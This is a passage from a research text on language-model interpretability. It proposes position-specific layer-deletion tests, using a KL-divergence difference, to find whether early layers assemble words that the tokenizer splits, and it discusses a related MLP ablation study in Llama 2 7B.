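Deleting a layer also tests something different from replacing a state with an average, which removes everything a position has accumulated so far. If deleting a layer harms the model's performance, the model depends on what that layer computes, but later layers may or may not need the token's identity.

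The sharper test, already suggested for layer 1, is to delete an early layer only at the last fragment of a split word and compare the damage with the same deletion at a single-token word. With D for the average KL divergence that the deletion of layer ℓ causes, the quantity of interest is

E(ℓ) = D_split(ℓ) − D_whole(ℓ)

The most closely matched comparison would use the same sentence twice, with "poor" once as a single token and once as po + or. The model should normally assemble the split version well, since otherwise there would be little assembly to disrupt. Words that the tokenizer always splits have no intact version, so their controls would have to match them in frequency, grammatical role, place in the sentence and how predictable the next token is. The word should come some way into the text, so that the first position and its massive activation stay exactly as they were, because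 later tokens can't affect earlier ones.

The explanations for early fragility predict different results:

| What the layer mainly does | Damage at split words | Damage at whole words | E(ℓ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completes the embedding of each token | large | large | near zero |
| Joins fragments into words | large | small | large |
| Gathers local context of every kind | moderate | moderate | near zero |
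| Produces the massive activation at the first position | small | small | near zero |

Telling the four meanings apart would require more than the KL divergence at the word itself. Predictions at later positions would show whether the model can still use the word later in the text. Probes at the last fragment could test separately whether the whole word is readable there and whether the fragment's own identity is still present.

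A small E(ℓ) would not rule out word assembly. If deleting layer 0 ruins the prediction at both kinds of word, the damage may hide any difference between them, and halving the layer's output instead of removing it would help. Another layer might also compensate for the missing one, so the test should include deleting layers 1 to 3 together at the same position. If E(ℓ) is large, one would have to check whether the same deletion does as much extra damage at the end of fixed phrases such as "social security".

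The method is practical, since Csordás and colleagues have already skipped layers at only some positions. Busigin and Pinter ran a similar test in Llama 2 7B, setting the output of a single MLP to zero only at the last fragment of split words. Removing the layer 1 MLP's output there reduced canonicity, the similarity to the intact word, from 0.95 to 0.78, the largest drop for any layer. Removing the output of any one MLP after layer 3 had almost no effect.

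They removed only the MLP and gave the model each word without a sentence around it. They also didn't run a comparable deletion on whole words, so it isn't clear how much of the drop comes from failing to join the fragments. Removing the MLP output of layer 0 did about as much damage, although their patches showed that no information about the first fragment reaches the last one before layer 1. The damage at layer 0 must therefore come only from losing the layer's processing of the last fragment, and some of the damage at layer 1 may have the same cause.
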